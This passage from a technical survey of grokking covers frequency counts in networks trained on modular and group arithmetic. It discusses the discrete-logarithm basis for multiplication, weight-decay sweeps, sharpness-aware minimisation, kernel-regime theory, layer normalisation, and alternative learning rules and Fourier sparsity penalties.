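Gu and colleagues' proof requires a network that solves the whole table with small weights, and they built one from about log q frequencies, where q is the number of elements. McCracken and colleagues' estimate of how many frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin also grows like log q. But the construction only puts an upper limit on the weight that a solution needs. Gu and colleagues did not show that the smallest-weight solutions use so few frequencies, or count the frequencies in trained networks.

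Their experiments do show that a network can learn part of the answer without the rest. In one table, each symbol combined an element of a two-element group with a symbol from a random 32 × 32 Latin square. Networks trained on 30% of this table got the two-valued part right over 98% of the time on unseen pairs, but their complete answers were no better than chance. Similarly, the sign representation in S₅ can generalise to new pairs long before the network can answer them fully.

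Renaming the rows, columns and symbols of a table does not change how hard it is to learn for a network that receives each input as a separate symbol. Gu and colleagues proved this for their smallest-weight solutions and tested it by scrambling the names in addition modulo 97. A scrambled table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, compared with two for the original. All 30 networks trained on scrambled tables still generalised, but none of the 24 trained on random Latin squares of similar complexity did. A task and the network that learns it can therefore look complicated under one set of names and simple under another.

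### Modular multiplication in two bases

For any prime p, multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p can be rewritten as addition modulo p − 1. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero number is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. The exponent of a number is called its discrete logarithm.

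*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Furuta and colleagues (2024) found components at all frequencies in transformers trained on multiplication, which suggested that multiplication needs a much less sparse solution than addition. Nguyen repeated the transformer experiment of Nanda and colleagues with the same settings, but on multiplication modulo 113. Nguyen then applied the Fourier transform separately with the numbers in their usual order and in the order of their discrete logarithms.

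| Measure | Usual order | Discrete-logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient (higher means sparser) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns describe the same trained weights. In the usual order, the spectrum is nearly flat, while in the order that matches the group, four frequencies are strong. Furuta and colleagues' observation was therefore correct for the basis they used, but it did not mean that the network had learned a mode for every frequency. Across ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found 4 to 7 key frequencies in the matching basis.

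The four frequencies in the main run, 2, 8, 47 and 56, are not interchangeable, because the exponents repeat after 112 steps and 112 is not prime. Frequency 56 only separates even exponents from odd ones, so it is a sign representation. Frequencies 2 and 8 also map some different numbers to the same value, and only 47 is faithful. A network restricted to the other three could not distinguish a number from its negative, so it could get at most half of the answers right.

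The count of four is based on the strength of each frequency in the embedding. Evidence from the neurons supports this count, but Nguyen did not report removing frequencies to measure how much each one contributes. The four frequencies are surviving modes, but the evidence that all of them are fully learned is incomplete.

### Predicting which representations survive

Even in the right basis, no current theory predicts which representations a network will keep. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as open problem MAIS-05. The problem is to find the probability of every possible set of learned representations as a function of the network's width and the strength of weight decay, given a finite group and a network with one hidden layer, random initial weights and a cross-entropy loss.

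He and colleagues have an answer for individual neurons in Abelian groups without weight decay, but the problem covers all finite groups and the whole course of training. Levine names the lists of representations from *A Toy Model of Universality* as the data a theorem would have to explain. Those networks were trained with AdamW, whereas the problem specifies gradient flow. All the listed runs also had a weight decay of 1, so testing how the probabilities depend on decay would require new experiments.

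## Other regularisers, optimisers and learning rules

Almost every nonlinear network discussed so far that kept only a few modes was trained with weight decay or an L2 penalty. Other experiments vary the decay, remove it or replace it. Most measure whether and when the network generalises, which does not show how many modes it keeps.

### How much weight decay a network needs

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied the weight decay of networks trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. One network had an embedding and four hidden layers of 512 GELU neurons, and was trained with gradient descent with momentum. Each setting had three runs of up to 400,000 steps. The delay is the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

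| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay | Decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Manir and Rupa call this a narrow "Goldilocks" range. The upper limit is sharp, since at a decay of 0.002 the network could not fit its training pairs. The lower limit may only reflect the length of the runs. The delay is almost inversely proportional to the decay, and if this held for smaller values, a decay of 0.00001 would need about 2 million steps.

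A one-layer transformer trained with AdamW generalised over a much wider range of weight decay. It failed to generalise at 0.01 but succeeded in every run at the five values from 0.1 to 5.0, and the sweep did not reach an upper limit. The shortest average delay, 24,000 steps, came at 5.0. However, a set of five runs at that value averaged 50,800 steps, the same as five runs at 1.0.

The transformer's best weight decay was 5,000 times the other network's, but the two optimisers apply decay differently. At these settings, decay removed 0.5% of each weight per step in the transformer, about 17 times as much as in the other network. The other network's figure was about 0.03%, which accounts for its momentum of 0.9 making the effective step about ten times the learning rate.

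Manir and Rupa also conclude that networks with four hidden layers fail to generalise unless they have shortcut connections. The five runs behind this claim used a decay of 0.002, which also failed in the sweep. Wider networks of the same depth succeeded without shortcuts when the decay was lower, so excessive decay explains the failure at least as well as depth does.

They measured the frequencies of only one transformer and two of the other networks. The five strongest components made up 98.5% of the power in the transformer's embedding and about 75% in the other two networks. One of the transformer's five components was the constant term, so the transformer had about four strong frequencies, similar to the transformers of Nanda and colleagues. Without the same measurement at other decay values, we cannot tell whether more decay leaves fewer frequencies in these networks, as it did in the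 embedding network of Ding and colleagues.

### Flat minima do not replace weight decay

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it. Researchers have long associated flat minima with good performance on new data, and Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether a preference for flatness can make a network grok. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) adds this preference by changing how the optimiser computes each gradient:

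1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move temporarily to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖, a point at distance ρ where the loss is higher.
3. Compute the gradient there and use it to update the original weights.

Larger values of ρ push training more strongly towards flat regions. Harwani used the transformer, loss and learning rate of Nanda and colleagues, and trained on 30% of the pairs. The table shows results for the one-layer transformer at p = 113. Its last column gives the curvature of the training loss in the steepest direction, so lower values mean flatter solutions.

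| Regularisation | Runs that generalised | Average epochs needed | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | – | 31% | 0.002 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 5,538 | 100% | 0.055 |
| SAM alone, eight values of ρ | 0 of 5 at each | – | 31% to 45% | 0.00001 to 0.002 |
| SAM (ρ = 1) and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 1,639 | 99.9% | 1.3 |

SAM alone also failed at p = 97 and in two-layer transformers. Combined with weight decay, it shortened the time to generalisation by a factor of up to 3.4 in the setting of the table, up to 4 at p = 97 and up to 2 in two-layer transformers. SAM computes two gradients per step, so the reduction in computation is only about half as large.

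These results are good evidence that SAM cannot replace weight decay in this setup. However, Harwani does not report the strength of the decay or the length of the runs, and run length matters because the unregularised network of Power and colleagues needed close to a million steps. Harwani also describes the failed networks as memorising, but their average accuracy on unseen pairs was between 26% and 45%, depending on the setting, while guessing would give about 1%.

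The curvature values make it doubtful that flatness itself produced the speed-up. The final networks trained with SAM and weight decay were sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, at every value of ρ in this setting. The values are also hard to interpret. Cross-entropy has very little curvature once a network is nearly certain of its answers, so a network can look flat simply because its weights have grown. Even without SAM, the unregularised networks were flatter than those with weight decay.

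Harwani used a small example to explain why flatness and weight size can favour different solutions. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorising network has one ReLU neuron for each training example, while a generalising network has one for each of the four combinations of the first two numbers. In both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each example.

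With d = 10, 100 training examples and a scale factor of 1, the squared weights add up to 9,200 in the memorising network and 16 in the generalising one. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network. But the curvature, summed over all directions, is 12 in both networks.

The memorising network has a smaller maximum curvature than the generalising one, because it spreads its total equally over 100 directions, 0.12 in each, while the generalising network has a curvature of at least 1 in some direction. 100 examples can produce curvature in at most 100 directions, so no solution with the same total can have a smaller maximum than the memorising one. Wherever SAM makes the memorising solution unstable, it also makes the generalising solution of the same scale unstable. Harwani proved that SAM can make the memorising solution unstable where ordinary gradient descent would stay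 at it, and suggests that this explains the speed-up. Because the generalising solution becomes unstable too, the example does not explain why SAM speeds up the change, although it explains well why weight decay selects the general solution.

Harwani did not measure how many frequencies the transformers kept. SAM may have brought the same set forward or changed it.

### The kernel regime and how weak regularisation ends it

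Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer a theory of why networks memorise modular addition first and why a weak penalty can later change this. It starts from an approximation. If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, the output for an input x is nearly linear in the change:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀).

The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity of x and x′, called the kernel, is the dot product ∇f(θ₀; x)·∇f(θ₀; x′). The initial weights θ₀ determine the kernel before training starts, so in this kernel regime the network fits the data without learning new features.

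Such a similarity is of little use for modular addition. Random initial weights do not favour any ordering of the numbers, so renaming the numbers would leave the similarities the same on average. The pair (9, 17) may resemble other pairs that contain 9 or 17, but it has no particular similarity to (10, 16), which has the same sum. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method with this symmetry cannot generalise well unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of all the examples, however large p is. They also proved that the initial kernel of a moderately wide network can fit the training data perfectly. The network can therefore memorise the training data without generalising before it learns any frequency.

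Once the network has fitted the training pairs and the loss gradient is close to zero, a weak penalty becomes the main influence on the weights, as weight decay does in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Over time, the penalty moves the weights far enough from their initial values that the kernel approximation fails. The kernel then changes, and the network can learn features suited to addition.

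The penalty in the theory is λ times the size of the largest single weight (the ℓ∞ norm). Mohamadi and colleagues chose it because other researchers had shown that Adam and AdamW implicitly bias training towards solutions where this norm is small. They proved that a two-layer network with squaring neurons generalises from a shrinking share of the data as p grows, if it fits the training set and keeps the norm small. The required share falls roughly as 1/p^(1/3) when the network classifies pairs, and roughly as 1/p when it checks whether a proposed answer c is correct for a and b.

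Experiments with two-layer networks support this order of events. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Reducing the initial weights shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and at small enough scales the delay disappeared. Smaller weights have to change by a larger multiple of their initial size to fit the data, so the network leaves the kernel regime earlier.

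The theorems concern generalisation rather than the number of frequencies, but a rough argument suggests that this norm would favour the full set of frequencies. Dividing one squaring neuron's strength among eight doubles an ordinary L2 penalty but halves the largest weight, so a penalty on the largest weight favours using every available neuron. If the neurons' strength is limited in this way, the mixture of frequencies with the largest margin, presumably the full set, should need the smallest weights. The argument is rough because the norm measures individual weights, not whole cosine waves.

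### What takes the place of weight decay

The kernel theory helps explain why some networks generalise without weight decay. Anything that makes the weights move far enough relative to their initial size, such as starting with small weights, can end the kernel regime. Gromov's networks, which grokked under plain gradient descent with no regulariser, also used a squared-error loss. Squared error gives each score a fixed target, so a network cannot keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, as it can with cross-entropy. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same architecture but report that gradient descent did not seem to find the exact solution that Gromov constructed.

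An optimiser can also control the size of the weights directly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* includes experiments with Nero, an optimiser that holds the norm of each neuron's incoming weights fixed and needs no weight decay. Networks trained with Nero on addition modulo 31 generalised between 4,450 and 7,000 epochs after fitting the training data, compared with 1,300 to 1,550 epochs for Adam with an L2 penalty.

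The same experiments show that weight decay does not guarantee generalisation. Feedback alignment is a learning rule that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Networks trained with it fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs despite weight decay. Their learning signal is not the true gradient of the loss, so it can keep adding weight in directions that do not affect the training answers. The final norm of the weight in these directions was between 5.3 and 8.5 under rules that generalised, and between 26 and 135 under rules that only memorised. Among networks trained with the same rule, however, this norm did not predict the outcome.

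### Layer normalisation and learning rate

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, question whether leaving the kernel regime explains grokking in transformers. They repeated the setup of Nanda and colleagues at p = 113 and found that the features just before the output changed throughout training. This does not entirely contradict the kernel account, because the transformer fits its training pairs within about 1,400 steps. Its features could have been nearly fixed at first and still have changed over most of a 10,000-step run.

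Singh and colleagues' stronger objection concerns a common test of the theory, which multiplies the network's output by a constant α. A larger α is supposed to keep the network in the kernel regime for longer. With squared error and plain gradient descent, it also makes the steps α² times larger, so earlier researchers divided the learning rate by α² to compensate. Adam already removes most of this scaling, so dividing the learning rate as well makes the steps too small and, in AdamW, also weakens weight decay. A larger α delayed generalisation when the learning rate was divided by α², but sped it up when they kept the learning rate fixed.

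They then added layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their spread, so the overall scale no longer carries information. Its position in the transformer made a large difference:

- Before the block of ReLU neurons, it produced the fastest generalisation.
- Before the whole attention layer, it helped only slightly.
- On the inputs that determine the attention scores, it prevented generalisation within 10,000 epochs.
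- On the values that attention passes on, it again sped up generalisation.

To find out why, Singh and colleagues took the transformer without normalisation and measured its training loss after scaling the inputs to the ReLU neurons to length 1. This loss rose sharply while the network was memorising and fell when it generalised. The memorised answers therefore depended on the scale of those inputs, and normalising them stops the network from memorising this way. Attention scores, by contrast, seem to need to vary in scale.

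Raising the learning rate or the weight decay λ also sped up generalisation. AdamW multiplies these two settings to get the decay per step, so the learning-rate experiment, which kept λ fixed, increased that decay too.

Models developed periodic embeddings at every layer-normalisation position in the main comparison. Singh and colleagues tracked this with the ratio of the variance between frequencies to the variance within them. The ratio rises when some frequencies become much stronger than others, but it can't distinguish three strong frequencies from eight. We therefore know that the position of layer normalisation changes when the frequencies emerge, but not whether it changes how many survive.

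### Backpropagation and deep feedback control

*Grokking Can Be Steered* counts frequencies under different learning rules. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and adds modulo 31, so 15 frequencies are available. The reference rule is backpropagation with Adam, cross-entropy loss and an L2 penalty of 0.001. Backpropagation passes the output error backwards through the network to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight.

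Deep feedback control (DFC) computes its learning signal with a controller, a feedback loop that adjusts the hidden activity while the network processes an example. Here, the controller moves the output toward a target 60% of the way from its current value to the correct one. Each layer's weights then change to bring the layer closer to producing the adjusted activity without the controller. The signal for each weight is proportional to the difference between the receiving neuron's activity with and without the controller, multiplied by the sending neuron's activity. Adam turns this signal into a step, as it does with the gradient in backpropagation.

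To compare the rules, the researchers kept only the strongest input frequencies and counted how many the network needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. The average was 6.7 frequencies for backpropagation and 9.3 for DFC. Both rules produced the usual frequency solution, but DFC spread it over more frequencies.

The comparison does not show which property of DFC is responsible, because its error signal also comes from squared error instead of cross-entropy and its networks had about half the weight norm. A more controlled experiment used credit equalisation, which keeps backpropagation and changes only the size of the gradients in the first hidden layer, so that every neuron's incoming weights receive a gradient of the same length. The next table gives test accuracy after keeping either the strongest frequencies or a random selection, averaged over five networks per rule.

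| Frequencies kept | Backpropagation, strongest | Backpropagation, random | Equalised, strongest | Equalised, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 69% | 43% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 86% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 93% | 80% |

The strongest frequencies do better than a random selection under both backpropagation and credit equalisation, so neither network relies equally on all 15. The advantage is smaller under credit equalisation, which means that the network depends on more frequencies. There is no random control for DFC. The figures measure how many frequencies a network needs for a given accuracy, which can be fewer than the number that survive in its weights.

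Equalisation had a much larger effect on the number of neurons in use. In the first hidden layer, which has 256 neurons, the effective number in use rose from 154 to 254, using a measure that counts weak neurons less. Training loss, margin and weight norm changed by only a few percent, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The explanation resembles the survival threshold for modes. Adam rescales the L2 penalty and the loss gradient together, so if a neuron's loss gradient is relatively small, the step mostly shrinks the neuron. Making the loss gradients equal prevents the penalty from dominating the step for some neurons. To check this, the experimenters rescaled only the penalty for each neuron, which again kept about 99% of the neurons in use. When they rescaled both together, the effective count stayed near 57%.

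Many neurons fell out of use between memorisation and generalisation. The effective count was above 99% when the network first fitted its training data, fell to between 59% and 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and then changed little. This is consistent with the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, in which most unused frequencies seem to have faded before the final cleanup.

The way an optimiser applies decay also matters. With AdamW, which applies decay outside Adam's rescaling, about 91% of the neurons remained in use without equalisation. With seven other optimisers, all using an L2 penalty or a similar form of decay, between 47% and 61% remained in use, although the delays before generalisation ranged from about 500 epochs to more than 13,000. The speed of generalisation is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons the final solution uses. It is probably an equally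 poor guide to the number of frequencies, but these measurements do not test that.

### Penalising frequencies directly

Weight decay affects the number of frequencies only indirectly. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, by Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, instead applies an L1 penalty to the Fourier transform of the embedding and output layers. This penalty sums the magnitudes of the coefficients rather than their squares, so it shrinks strong and weak coefficients at the same rate and can reduce the weak ones to zero. This is soft thresholding again, but in a single layer and applied directly to the frequencies.

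The method avoided the usual delay and made training up to three times faster. Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. The models used the same frequencies for addition and subtraction, but mixed the frequencies for addition and multiplication in the same embedding dimensions. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions separated the mixed frequencies, which makes it easier to intervene on one operation without affecting the other.

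The penalty builds part of the solution into training, because the experimenter must know the basis in which the solution is sparse. For multiplication, Nguyen found a sparse spectrum only after ordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

Even in the right basis, an L1 penalty may not reduce the number of frequencies the network uses. If it applies to each coefficient separately, it can leave each embedding dimension with a single frequency that differs between dimensions. A frequency disappears from the network only if the penalty removes it from every dimension. The reported speed-up shows that encouraging sparsity helps the network learn the general solution sooner, but measuring how many frequencies the penalty removes would require counting those that remain at several penalty strengths.
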